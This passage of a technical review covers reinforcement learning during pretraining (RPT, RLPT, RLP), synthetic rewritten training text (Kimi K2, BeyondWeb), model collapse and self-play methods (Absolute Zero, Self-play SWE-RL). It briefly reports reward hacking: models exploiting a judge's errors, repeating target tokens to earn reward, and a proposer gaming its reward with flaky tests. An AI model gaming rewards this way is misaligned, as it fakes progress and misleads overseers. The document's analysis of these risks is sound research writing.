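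The team, mostly at the Chinese company Tencent, first required a prediction to match exactly one sentence. This rejected good predictions that continued into the next sentence, and the improvement on benchmarks was limited. The team then accepted any prediction that matched the opening of the continuation, which made training steadier and led to longer reasoning and better results in mathematics. But the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem that RLVR avoids. Dong and colleagues chose exact matching partly for this reason.

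RLPT started from pretrained Llama and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion weights, after supervised fine-tuning to follow instructions. The training text included Wikipedia, scientific papers, online conversations, and selected mathematics questions and answers. The average score on six general benchmarks rose by about 3 points for the 3-billion-weight Llama model, and by 4.2 and 2.0 points for the Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion weights, respectively. The team also compared RLPT with RLVR on the 4-billion-weight model.

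| Training after pretraining | Five mathematics benchmarks, average pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@1 | AIME 2024, pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 46.0% | 20.6% | 40.3% |
| Fine-tuning, RLPT | 51.8% | 27.2% | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning, RLVR | 52.5% | 27.6% | 49.8% |
| Fine-tuning, RLPT, RLVR | 54.3% | 29.9% | 53.5% |

RLPT alone did almost as well as RLVR on the first attempt. Using both added 1.8 points to the average and raised pass@8 on AIME, so the extra stage did not make later reinforcement learning less effective. But the combined model had more training overall, and a longer RLVR run might have gained some of those points. The corpus also included mathematics questions, which makes this a less convincing test of training on ordinary prose.

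In the version published at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) report improvements of 4.6% in continued pretraining and 3.4% after post-training for the 8-billion-weight model.

### RLP: a reward for a useful thought

*RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, October 2025), developed largely at the chip company NVIDIA, rewards a thought according to how much it helps the model predict the next token. This removes the need for either an exact match or a judge.

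1. The training program picks one random position in a document.
2. The model writes 16 thoughts about what comes next, without seeing the real continuation.
3. The program places each thought after the text so far, and records the probability that the model then gives to the real next token.
4. A slowly updated copy of the model rates the same token without a thought.
5. The program compares the two probabilities to calculate the reward, then updates the model on the thought tokens much as GRPO does.

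The reward for a thought c is

r(c) = ln p(next token | text, c) − ln p̄(next token | text)

where p is the model's probability and p̄ is the copy's. If a thought raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the reward is ln(0.5/0.2) = ln 2.5, or about 0.92. To get the advantage, the program subtracts the group's mean reward and multiplies by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of thoughts. The table works this out for a group of four.

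| Probability without a thought | Probability with it | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | +1.01 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | +0.41 | +0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.21 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | −0.69 | −1.13 |

Under RPT, a thought that gave the correct word a probability of 0.5 would earn a reward of 1 half the time and 0 the other half. RLP calculates its reward from the probability itself, so the reward is less random. It also gives a higher reward to a thought that raises an unlikely word's probability from 0.01 to 0.02 than to one that leaves it unchanged. Because the reward is logarithmic, the model earns the most on average when its probabilities match how often each word occurs, so RLP does not share RPT's bias towards the most likely word.

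Hatamizadeh and colleagues present the slowly updated copy as a safeguard against inflated rewards, but in the algorithm as published it has no effect on the weights. The program subtracts the same baseline, computed from the copy's probability, from the reward of every thought in a group, so the baseline cancels when the program subtracts the group's mean. If the copy's probability were 0.05, every reward in the table would rise by 1.39 and every advantage would stay the same. The team reports average scores from 38.8% to 39.5% for different update speeds of the copy. If the baseline cancels, these differences probably reflect chance and roughly indicate how much scores vary between runs.

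The program therefore also reinforces the least harmful thought when all of them make the prediction worse. Hatamizadeh and colleagues show that this reinforcement raises the expected reward, but it never teaches the model that it would predict better without a thought.

RLP omits the usual next-token loss and trains only on the thoughts, so the model gets little direct practice in reproducing the document and probably learns few new facts from it. In one recorded example, a news report about a school ornament competition breaks off at "The four winning classes will". The model writes that the next sentence will probably say what the classes receive or how the ornaments will be displayed, and that it should keep a neutral news tone. Such a thought can help predict the next word, but it involves much less reasoning than a step in a proof.

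### Better reasoning or better use of old knowledge

The designs and tests differ enough that their headline gains are hard to compare.

| | RPT | RLPT (2025 version) | RLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 for an exact match | 1 for the same meaning | Log of the gain in probability |
| Starting models | 14 billion weights, already trained to reason | 3 to 8 billion weights, fine-tuned on instructions | 1.7 to 14 billion weights, pretrained only |
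| Text | Competition mathematics | Web text, papers, mathematics questions | Mathematics, papers, web pages, reasoning data |
| Attempts per prediction | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Control with equal compute | None | None | One, with 1.7 billion weights |

RLP's largest gain was on Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2, an NVIDIA model with 12 billion weights. RLP started from a version trained on 19.8 trillion tokens and used 250 million more, while the comparison model continued ordinary pretraining to 20 trillion. For Qwen3-1.7B, both methods used the same 1 billion tokens. All the models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR.

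| Average score | Plain pretraining | RLP | Plain, after post-training | RLP, after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 30.9% | 36.0% | 39.9% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B-v2 | 42.8% | 61.3% | 65.3% | 68.1% |

RLP's lead over the plain model on Nemotron fell from 18.5 points to 2.8 after post-training, and its lead on Qwen halved. Most of the initial advantage disappeared once the plain model had also learned to answer questions, although Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe the gains as compounding. On science questions after post-training, RLP was ahead by 5.6 points when each model gave its single most probable answer, but behind by 2.0 when the team averaged over four sampled answers.

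Nemotron's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 54% to 79% after RLP on 250 million tokens. So few tokens are unlikely to have taught it much science. RLP more plausibly taught it to use knowledge it already had. An earlier version of the same model, with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, scored 11.6% on MMLU, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests that many of its replies contained no usable answer. RLP raised the earlier version's average in mathematics from 21.9% to 50.1%, but the team did not report a matched control for this version.

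Li and colleagues' results show why the size of the gain depends on the starting model. Instruction fine-tuning alone raised the 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model's average on the six general benchmarks from 21.4% to 50.6%, and RLPT then added 4.2 points. When the comparison model has already learned to answer questions, RLPT and RLP give similar gains, mostly between 2 and 4 points. These gains are useful but much smaller than the 43% relative gain that Hatamizadeh and colleagues report for Nemotron before post-training.

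Two further experiments suggest that RLP mainly teaches a habit of careful reasoning. The 1.7-billion-weight model's average benchmark score rose from 34.2% to between 41.4% and 43.4%, depending on which of six kinds of text it was trained on. Training on web pages gave 42.1%, more than academic papers or mathematics textbooks did, although these pages were question-and-answer pairs and not a random sample of the web. The maximum length of a thought mattered much more. With a limit of 64 tokens, the average fell to 11.5%, about a third of the model's score before RLP. It was 24.7% at 512 tokens and 42.2% at 2,048. A model trained to write very short thoughts may have kept writing them on the benchmarks, where it needed longer ones.

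Both starting models had only been pretrained, but their pretraining had already exposed them to reasoning. Nemotron's pretraining data included text written by DeepSeek's R1 and other models. It is therefore unclear whether RLP could create reasoning in a model trained without any worked-out chains of thought.

### The cost of thinking before each prediction

Plain pretraining processes all the tokens of a document in parallel and learns from every one. With RLP's settings, a single prediction can require 16 × 2,048 = 32,768 thought tokens. Applying this to every token of a 1-billion-token corpus would take up to 33 trillion thought tokens, about six times as many tokens as the larger Olmo 3 model's main pretraining used. The model would also learn little per token because each chain of reasoning earns only one reward, which is the shortage of information that Ord described.

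None of the methods generates a thought for every token. RPT skips easy tokens, which avoids wasted attempts but requires a screening model and does not shorten the thoughts. RLPT generates one thought per sentence, so a 25-token sentence needs one thought instead of 25, but the judge must also assess each prediction. RLP uses one random token per document. Its run on 170 million tokens had 200 steps of 512 documents, so it rewarded predictions at about 102,000 positions, or 0.06% of the text. All three methods are closer in scale to an ordinary reinforcement learning run than to pretraining.

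These savings make the methods practical, but whether they are worth using depends on how much plain pretraining could achieve with the same compute. Hatamizadeh and colleagues made this comparison on Qwen3-1.7B with a dataset of reasoning questions and answers.

| Training | Text tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 34.2% |
| Plain pretraining, equal text | 170 million | 35.0% |
| Plain pretraining, equal compute | 6 billion | 38.0% |
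| RLP | 170 million | 43.4% |

RLP led by 5.3 points at equal compute. An appendix gives the gap as 7.8 points, but it uses the score of a different control run. The compute comparison slightly disadvantages plain pretraining. The paper counts each generated token as one training token and calls this generous to the control, because generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight and training on one takes about 6. But RLP generates its thoughts and then trains on them, which takes about 8 operations per weight, so the control should have had up to 8 billion tokens. The extra text would probably not change the result, since 35 times as much text improved the score by only 3 points.

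A larger problem is that the team did not apply fine-tuning and RLVR to the equal-compute control. The post-training results for Qwen come from the comparison with equal text, where RLP had used far more compute. If the 5.3-point lead halved as the other lead did, RLP would still be ahead, but a longer RLVR run might provide a gain as large as the remaining lead. In the Qwen3-14B test, the average rose from 60.7% to 65.0%, but the team reported no control with further plain pretraining.

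In another test, each RLP step took 2.25 times as long as a step of supervised fine-tuning on the same number of examples. This ratio is for time on particular hardware, so it isn't comparable to the 35-fold difference in computing per token of text.

Developers could reduce the compute needed by having the model generate fewer thoughts per position. Four thoughts gave an average score of 41.4% and sixteen gave 42.2%, a difference close to the variation between runs. Shortening the thoughts is a worse way to save compute, given the results with low length limits. A more informative reward may also help. When both methods started from Qwen3-1.7B and used the same number of rewarded tokens, RLP reached 42.9% and RPT reached 35.7%. RPT barely improved on the starting model, which had no earlier reasoning training to help it earn exact matches. RLP's developers ran this comparison on a model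 about an eighth the size of the one for which Dong and colleagues designed RPT.

*LoopRPT* (2026) applies the RPT idea to models that pass an internal state through the same layers several times before predicting a token, so the additional reasoning produces no text. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) changes the rewards of pretraining without adding any reasoning. Ordinary cross-entropy training is equivalent to reinforcement learning with a reward of 1/p for drawing the correct token, where p is the model's probability for that token. A correct token with a probability of 0.2 thus carries a reward of 5. *Diversity or Precision?* adjusts this reward and treats incorrect tokens differently according to their rank, to shape how widely a model explores in later reinforcement learning. This takes little more compute than plain pretraining, but omits the practice in reasoning that RPT and RLP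 are meant to provide.

How much RLP helps also depends on when it is applied. Hatamizadeh and colleagues got their strongest final results by applying it late in pretraining, which fits the dependence on pretraining that Shen and colleagues found in their chess models.

### Shortcuts and later versions

A reward based on probabilities can encourage behaviour other than good reasoning. Dong and colleagues criticise Quiet-STaR, a 2024 method that also rewarded helpful thoughts, because its models tended to earn the reward by repeating the target token in their thoughts. In RLP, the model writes each thought before it sees the real token, so the thought can contain that token only as a guess. But the same network writes the thoughts and scores their usefulness, so the thoughts and the scoring change together during training.

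*Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a reasoning model writes a forecast of a hidden passage, and a separate, fixed model measures how much the forecast raises the passage's probability. The benchmark compares this gain with the gain from a control text under the same budget and limits how much a single token can contribute. These precautions would also suit a training reward, because they make it harder to raise the score with extra length or one lucky word.

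Logarithmic rewards may also shorten a model's reasoning, at least at first. In experiments with reference answers, *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that chains of thought initially became shorter under these rewards, then recovered their length in subjects with checkable answers. Rewards based on the probability itself, without the logarithm, did not cause this shortening. The researchers have no complete explanation, though shorter chains earned higher rewards early in training. RLP uses a logarithmic reward and performs badly with short thoughts, so developers who scale it up would need to watch for shrinking chains of thought.

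*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (January 2026) adds a preparatory phase in which a teacher model inserts thoughts into pretraining text and the student learns to imitate them. In the reinforcement learning phase that follows, the student writes its own thoughts and predicts the next passage. The preparation should reduce the early failures that RPT faced, but it again depends on a teacher that can already reason.

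It is still unclear how far any of these methods would scale. Dong and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to RPT's accuracy at six points between 100 and 1,200 training steps, using one model and one set of mathematics texts. Li and colleagues report a similar trend for RLPT on several benchmarks. Neither trend shows whether the gains would survive post-training at a larger scale. Testing this would require training a model on general text, along with a control given the same total compute, and then putting both through the same RLVR.

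## Kimi K2 and BeyondWeb: rewritten and synthetic training text

RPT, RLPT and RLP help a model learn more from a passage by having it reason about what comes next. Developers can also have a model rewrite the passage, then pretrain on both versions with the ordinary next-token loss. This takes one generation per passage, whereas RLP generates a group of thoughts to predict a single token. The rewritten passage is synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has produced. Rewriting leaves the reinforcement learning stage unchanged and aims to give it a better starting model. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, a better starting model led to better results.

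### How much human text is left

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2024) estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, allowing for quality and some repetition. The estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion. If trends continued, language models would use it all sometime between 2026 and 2032.

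DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, one of the largest open models, on 33 trillion tokens, about a third of the lower figure of 100 trillion and a ninth of the central estimate of 300 trillion. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that pretraining compute grows fourfold a year and web text by only 3%. Under a common rule that keeps tokens in proportion to weights, four times the compute is enough to train a model twice as large on twice as much text. A corpus of 33 trillion tokens that doubled every year would pass 100 trillion in under two years and 300 trillion in a little over three. This assumes that pretraining gets its full share of the new compute, which is doubtful if developers move more of it to reinforcement learning.

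### What repetition can still give

When training text is scarce, a model can be trained on the same text repeatedly, but this helps only up to a point. Kim and colleagues tested this with 200 million tokens of web text, using as much compute as helped. For a model with 300 million weights, more passes through the text (epochs) first lowered the error on unseen text and then raised it, because the model began to memorise its training set, a problem called overfitting. Larger models didn't solve the problem, and one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.

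Much of the trouble came from a setting that developers had copied from earlier work. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each training step, which makes memorising harder. The usual value is 0.1, and the best value for the largest models turned out to be 3.2. With this change, the error fell steadily as the models grew:

error = 0.05 / N^1.02 + 3.43

N is the number of weights in billions. The first term approaches zero as N grows, so 3.43 is the lowest error the recipe could reach on this text with a model of unlimited size.

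Kim and colleagues reduced the error further with ensembles, groups of models trained separately on the same text, whose predictions they averaged. Each member picks up somewhat different patterns. The third column of the table below shows the error converted into the geometric average probability that the model gives to the correct token.

| Recipe, 200 million tokens of text | Error | Probability of correct token | Text the standard recipe would need |
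|---|---|---|---|
| Standard repetition, best result | 3.75 | 2.4% | 1× |
| Stronger weight decay, unlimited size | 3.43 | 3.2% | 2.3× |
| Ensembles as well, unlimited size and number | 3.17 | 4.2% | 5.2× |

The last row extrapolates twice, first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. The team did train an ensemble of five models with 1.4 billion weights each, which gave the same benefit as 3.75 times as much text. The advantage held up to 1.6 billion tokens, the most the team tried, but DeepSeek used about 20,000 times as many for V4-Pro. If the advantage held at that scale and demand for text doubled every year, a fivefold reduction in the text needed would postpone the shortage by a little over two years.

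An ensemble takes more compute to run than a single model because every member has to process every token, but distillation removes most of the extra compute. An ensemble of eight 300-million-weight models had an error of 3.32. The team used it to generate text without any prompt, then trained a new model, the same size as one member, on both this text and the original. The new model had an error of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best single model trained only on the original text.

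The method also worked on the more practical task of further training a 3-billion-weight Llama model on mathematical web pages. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics benchmarks, while one model trained on the full 73 billion tokens averaged 39.2%. Kim and colleagues describe this as a 17.5-fold gain in data efficiency. But about half of the ensemble's lead over a default run on 4 billion tokens came from smaller batches and repetition. The 73-billion-token run kept the default settings and might have improved with the same changes.

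### Kimi K2: one rewrite or ten

Moonshot, whose K2.5 model Cursor used for Composer 2.5, compared rewriting training text with repeating it. *Kimi K2* (2025), its report on K2.5's predecessor, describes a pipeline for rewriting fact-dense text. Language models tend to cut long outputs short, so the pipeline divides a document into segments, has a model rewrite them in order with the preceding text as context, and joins the results. The prompts vary the style and point of view. A final check compares the meaning of each rewrite with that of its source.

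Moonshot further trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text in three ways, then measured its accuracy on SimpleQA's factual questions.

| Training text | Passes | SimpleQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 23.8% |
| One rewrite | 10 | 27.4% |
| Ten different rewrites | 1 | 28.9% |

Ten versions did best, perhaps because a model trained on only one wording of a fact may learn the wording better than the fact. But a single rewrite, repeated as often as the original, gave 70% of the total gain, so the form of the rewritten text seems to matter more than its variety. The gain could also come from facts that the rewriting model added, since a check on overall meaning could miss small additions.

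Moonshot used the method more cautiously in the full training run of 15.5 trillion tokens, where it rewrote each large collection at most twice. It also rewrote mathematical documents in the style of study notes and translated others into English. *Kimi K2* lists several unsolved problems with extending the method, including factual errors that the rewriting model introduces and the difficulty of covering many kinds of source. It does not compare the finished model with one trained without rewrites.

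### BeyondWeb: rewriting against other synthetic text

DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, ran a broader set of tests for *BeyondWeb* (2025). Some developers make synthetic text by giving a large model a list of topics and asking it to write textbooks, blog posts or stories, so the facts come from the model's weights. The best-known example is Cosmopedia, an open dataset of 27 billion tokens. Others have a model rephrase existing web pages. WRAP rephrases them as questions and answers, and NVIDIA used several formats for Nemotron-Synth. DatologyAI also rephrased pages to make its own dataset, BeyondWeb, varying the format, using a teaching tone in places, and reorganising pages to pack more information into fewer words.

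For the main comparison, the company trained models of three sizes, the smallest on 1 trillion tokens and the other two on 180 billion each. All the training mixtures were 60% ordinary web text from a collection called RedPajama and 40% synthetic text. The scores are averages over 14 benchmarks.

| Training text | 1 billion weights | 3 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7% | 53.5% | 56.6% |
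| With WRAP | 52.5% | 55.3% | 58.4% |
| With Cosmopedia | 52.2% | 55.8% | 58.6% |
| With Nemotron-Synth | 54.3% | 58.8% | 61.1% |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4% | 60.8% | 63.7% |

BeyondWeb has the highest average at all three sizes, about 7 points above RedPajama alone. But some of the comparisons with other synthetic datasets are uneven. Training the smallest model took 400 billion synthetic tokens, which meant repeating Cosmopedia about 15 times. WRAP rephrased ordinary RedPajama pages, while BeyondWeb started from selected pages in another collection. Nemotron-Synth also started from selected pages and is large enough to avoid repetition, so the most informative result is BeyondWeb's lead over it, which is 3.1 points for the smallest model and 2.0 and 2.6 points for the two larger ones.

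DatologyAI controlled the source better in its smaller experiments. It trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them high-quality web text, and varied the other half.

| Second half of the training text | Average score |
|---|---|
| The same web text again | 45.5% |
| New web text of the same quality | 46.2% |
| A model's continuations of the web text | 46.2% |
| A model's summaries of the web text | 46.7% |
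| Cosmopedia | 47.1% |
| Rephrased low-quality web pages | 48.6% |
| The same web text, rephrased | 49.2% |
| BeyondWeb | 50.4% |

DatologyAI concludes that well-made synthetic text can break through the "data wall", but the first two rows suggest a more modest reading. Replacing the repeated half with new human text gained only 0.7 points, so these models were hardly short of data. Rephrasing the same pages gained 3.7 points, most of which must come from something other than making up for missing text. The experiment doesn't show whether rephrasing would help as much after ten or twenty repetitions, where overfitting sets in.

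Rephrasing takes fairly little computing, because generating a token uses about a third as much per weight as training on one. If a 3-billion-weight model reads a page and writes a version of similar length, this adds roughly a quarter to the computing needed to train an 8-billion-weight model on the result. Later models can reuse the same text. In DatologyAI's test, an 8-billion-weight model trained on 23 billion tokens of BeyondWeb matched the score of one trained on 180 billion tokens of RedPajama, so training would save far more computing than the rewriting used. The company doesn't count the rewriting in its claim that training is 7.7 times faster.

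A larger study led by Hugging Face, *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026), supports the main finding. The team generated more than a trillion tokens to compare prompts, generators and sources. Structured formats such as tables, math problems, FAQs and tutorials consistently beat both selected web text and earlier synthetic datasets. The choice of human text to mix in also had a substantial effect, so comparisons like DatologyAI's call for caution. The team used its findings to build FinePhrase, an open dataset of 486 billion tokens, and reports generation costs up to 30 times lower than earlier methods.

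### Where new information enters

Any fact in a rewrite must come from the source text or the rewriting model. If synthetic text improves a model, either the text gave it new information or the model made better use of information it already had.

Kim and colleagues have the clearest evidence that generated text can help a model make better use of the same data. In one experiment, a 300-million-weight model wrote training text for a new model of the same size and design. The first model had learned only from the 200 million tokens of web text, so it had no outside knowledge to pass on. The new model, trained on both the web text and the generated text, reached an error of about 3.43, against 3.57 for the best model trained on web text alone. One explanation, which the team takes from earlier theoretical work, is that the new model combines what the first model learned with what it learns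 itself, much like an ensemble of two models.

DatologyAI's rewriting models had seen far more text than the models they were helping to train, so some of their knowledge could have leaked into the rewrites. The company acknowledges this possibility for its continuations. But better-informed rewriting models didn't produce better training text, which suggests that such leaks weren't the main benefit. OLMo-2-7B scored lowest of four rewriting models on general benchmarks, at 59.6%, but a model trained on its rewrites scored highest, at 49.9%. Phi-4 scored 66.6%, and a model trained on its rewrites scored 49.5%. The size of the rewriting model mattered somewhat more. Models trained on rewrites from Llama models with 1 billion, 3 billion and 8 billion weights scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2%, respectively.

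The rewriting models may instead pass on a style. They had all learned to follow instructions and answer questions, and DatologyAI's benchmarks consist of questions. DatologyAI tested this explanation by raising the share of natural conversation in the web text from under 4% to 50%, which raised accuracy by only 0.9 points. This is some evidence that style isn't the whole explanation, but natural conversation, such as transcripts and forum threads, resembles a benchmark much less than generated questions and answers do.

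If part of the gain comes from style, later training may provide that part anyway, much as most of RLP's lead on Nemotron disappeared after later training. DatologyAI tested its models right after pretraining, on 14 benchmarks that include no mathematics or programming, so its results don't show how much of the gain would remain after RLVR.

When the synthetic text contains solutions to problems, the generator's ability probably matters more, because it has to solve the problem rather than reword a page. Developers act as if it does. The Korean company SK Telecom used its own models and stronger open models than before to make new synthetic data for its 8.2-trillion-token corpus, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). This is close to distillation, and it also depends on someone having trained the stronger model.

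Filtering can also add new information. If a program checks eight equally likely solutions and keeps the only correct one, this adds log₂ 8 = 3 bits that the generator did not have. A test suite or proof checker can do this without a person or a better model. For ordinary prose, the filter is usually a classifier that scores quality. Its effect was modest in DatologyAI's experiment, where rephrasing good pages beat rephrasing poor ones by 0.6 points.

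### Model collapse

The best-known objection to synthetic data is that errors accumulate when models learn from other models. The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data…* cites a 2024 *Nature* paper by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who found that models degrade when each one trains on the output of the last, a problem researchers now call model collapse.

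For example, suppose 1% of human documents mention some fact, and each new model trains only on 100 documents written by the previous model. Even if every model perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training text, there is a 37% chance that the first 100 documents omit the fact, in which case no later model can recover it. Over enough generations, the chance of losing the fact rises to 99%. Rare knowledge disappears first, and the text becomes increasingly uniform.

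The fact cannot disappear this way if developers keep the human documents and add the synthetic ones to them. Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors found that models collapsed when synthetic data replaced human data, but not when the two accumulated. Kim and colleagues object that these experiments matched neither the amount of data nor the compute between conditions. Their own result with a teacher and student of the same size is stronger evidence for one generation, because they fixed the amount of human text and tuned the competing models carefully, but it doesn't show what would happen after ten generations.

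Current methods follow the advice to keep human text. DatologyAI's mixtures are at least half web pages. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) studies how the error changes with the number of rewrites per document. It repeats the original documents in a separate stream and also includes them among the rewrites. Rewriting also starts every synthetic passage from a human one, so a rare fact in the source has a good chance of surviving.

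On the open web, however, developers don't control the mix of human and synthetic text. Machine-written pages replace human ones in a crawl without any label, and nobody knows which model wrote them or what source text it used. DeepSeek filtered its web data for V4 to remove mass-produced machine text and pages built from templates. *DeepSeek-V4* gives model collapse as the reason but includes no test of what the filter achieved. The Next Web reports that other companies have bought second-hand books printed before 2022 because they predate the spread of generated text. Avoiding such text is compatible with using synthetic data deliberately. Microsoft used about 400 billion synthetic tokens to train Phi-4, and NVIDIA has released a synthetic corpus of about 10 trillion tokens.

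### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for founding reinforcement learning, and his former student Khurram Javed called synthetic data "a big mistake" on a podcast published as Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. The Next Web quotes one of Sutton's reasons: "There’s no way we can have synthetic data for other people’s minds." He also argues that the world is always more complex than any model of it, so a simulation leaves out most of what an agent would meet. And a person has to decide what data to generate, which brings back the human judgement that he thinks AI research should learn to do without.

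The results for K2 and BeyondWeb don't contradict the first two points. Rewriting gets more out of what people have already written, but a model can't learn from it how a particular customer will react or what happens in an experiment nobody has run. The Next Web notes that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where a checker can supply an answer that no human text contains. The point about human judgement applies to BeyondWeb and FinePhrase, whose gains depended on people choosing good formats, but much less to the self-distillation of Kim and colleagues, which needs no prompts.

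Sutton wants agents to learn from their own experience. That could include the results of tasks a model sets itself and its work for users after release. Both can provide information that was never in the training text. He and Javed have founded the company Oak Lab to build a trillion-parameter system that never stops learning, which he expects to take five to ten years. If the central estimate of the remaining stock of text is right, developers who keep doubling their training text would run short before then.

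## Absolute Zero and Self-play SWE-RL: models that set their own tasks

In self-play, a model produces new experience by creating the tasks or opponents it learns from. When a program checks the results, self-play extends RLVR by automating the supply of problems. If this worked indefinitely, people would no longer have to write harder problems as models improved.

### From AlphaZero to open tasks

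Programs have learned board games by playing against themselves since the 1950s. The best-known example is DeepMind's AlphaZero, which in 2017 reached superhuman play in Go, chess and shogi when given only the rules. Its predecessor AlphaGo was first trained on records of human games, and the versions trained without them became stronger.

Go suits self-play unusually well. Every game ends with a winner under fixed rules, so a player can't earn a reward by exploiting mistakes in the scoring. The opponent is a copy of the learner and always about as strong, so the games are neither too easy nor too hard. One side's win is the other's loss, so a copy can do better only by playing better.

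Writing software and proving theorems have no natural opponent, so researchers split the work between a proposer, which sets tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. The proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver can only sometimes complete. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) shows in an appendix that a clever enough proposer can collect this reward while the solver learns nothing, a weakness that self-play in Go lacks. The proposer could write a test that passes at random one time in five, which fixes the success rate at 20% whatever the solver does. If the rules ban randomness, it could set longer and longer multiplications, and the solver would practise nothing else until it stopped improving.

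Early self-play methods for language models avoided open-ended tasks. In SPIN (2024), a model trained against its own previous version, with human text as the target. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) notes that this method provably converges to the distribution of the human data, so it cannot take the model beyond that data. Later systems let the model write the problems.

### Absolute Zero: a proposer and a solver in one model

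In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a single model to write and solve small Python exercises. Each exercise consists of a program, an input and the program's output for that input. The solver is given two of these and has to supply the third. Predicting the output requires working through the code, while finding an input that gives a known output takes trial and error. When the program is missing, the solver has to write it from input-output examples and a short description.

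For the first two kinds, one round runs as follows.

1. The model reads a few of its earlier exercises and writes a new program and input that differ from them.
2. A Python executor runs the program twice. It rejects programs that crash, use restricted software packages or give two different outputs. The output of a valid program becomes the answer key.
3. The same model, with a different prompt, attempts the exercise several times.
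4. The executor checks the attempts, and the training program rewards both roles and updates the shared weights.

If s is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and r = 0 if s = 0 or s = 1.

If the solver succeeds in 3 of 8 tries, the proposer's reward is 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. The proposer gets nothing for exercises that the solver always or never solves, and a penalty for badly formed ones. The reward is larger when the solver succeeds less often, but an almost impossible exercise will probably get no successes in eight tries, and so no reward. If the true chance of success is p, the expected reward with eight tries is 1 − p − (1 − p)⁸. This is highest at p ≈ 0.26, so the proposer does best with exercises that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time.

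Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program that returns its input unchanged. They tested the trained models on three coding benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which uses this kind of exercise. The overall score is the mean of the coding and mathematics averages.

| Starting model | Further training | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 52.0% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
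| Qwen2.5-7B | Alibaba's instruction training | 56.3% | 37.0% | 46.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on 57,000 curated mathematics problems | 55.6% | 41.6% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero | 55.2% | 38.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | None | 56.6% | 23.9% | 40.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | RLVR on 22,000 curated coding problems | 60.0% | 28.5% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | Absolute Zero | 61.6% | 39.1% | 50.4% |

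Absolute Zero's main claim is that self-play with no human problems beat the best model trained on curated ones by 1.8 points, 50.4% to 48.6%, but the two models had different starting points. When training started from the plain Qwen model, curated mathematics problems beat self-play by the same margin. Self-play has a clear lead only when training starts from the coding model, and most of that lead is in mathematics, which the coding baseline did not practise. The result is still strong for a method that needs no collected problems. Some of the component scores are noisy. For example, the coding model's rise from 6.7% to 20.0% on AIME 2024 represents four more correct answers out of 30, with one attempt at each problem.

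In an experiment on the plain model, Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and let the proposer run on prompts alone. The overall score was 45.4%, which kept 80% of the gain from training both. Removing the earlier exercises from the proposer's prompt lowered the score more, to 43.8%. Variety in the exercises seems to have mattered more than rewarding the proposer for choosing the right difficulty.

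### Self-play SWE-RL: planting bugs and repairing them

Short Python exercises contain little of what a programmer needs to know. Wei and colleagues, most of them at Meta, argue that a person who learned only from the Python interpreter could master the language but would never pick up the knowledge stored in real software projects. Their method, Self-play SWE-RL, therefore has a model plant bugs in real repositories and then repair them.

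1. As the bug-injector, the model explores a repository and works out how to run its tests. It then removes code from several files or undoes old changes recorded in the project's history.
2. It deletes or weakens the tests that would reveal the damage.
3. A program checks the result. The selected tests must pass on the original code, enough of them must fail on the damaged code, and weakening the tests must hide some of the failures. The program also restores each damaged file on its own to confirm that the file contributes to the bug.
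4. As the solver, the model receives the damaged code and the tests missing from it, which specify what the code should do. It makes eight attempts.
5. The program puts the original test files back, so that the solver cannot pass by editing them, and runs the tests. A repair earns +1 if every test passes and −1 otherwise.

A failed repair can become a new bug for the solver to fix, because it often resembles the half-correct code that programmers write. The injector's reward is the one from Absolute Zero, multiplied by 1.8 and then reduced by 0.8, so it peaks at the same success rate.

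| Successes out of 8 | Absolute Zero, proposer's reward | Self-play SWE-RL, injector's reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.800 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.775 |
| 3 | 0.625 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.125 | −0.575 |
| 8 | 0 | −0.800 |

A bug that fails the checks costs the injector a full point.

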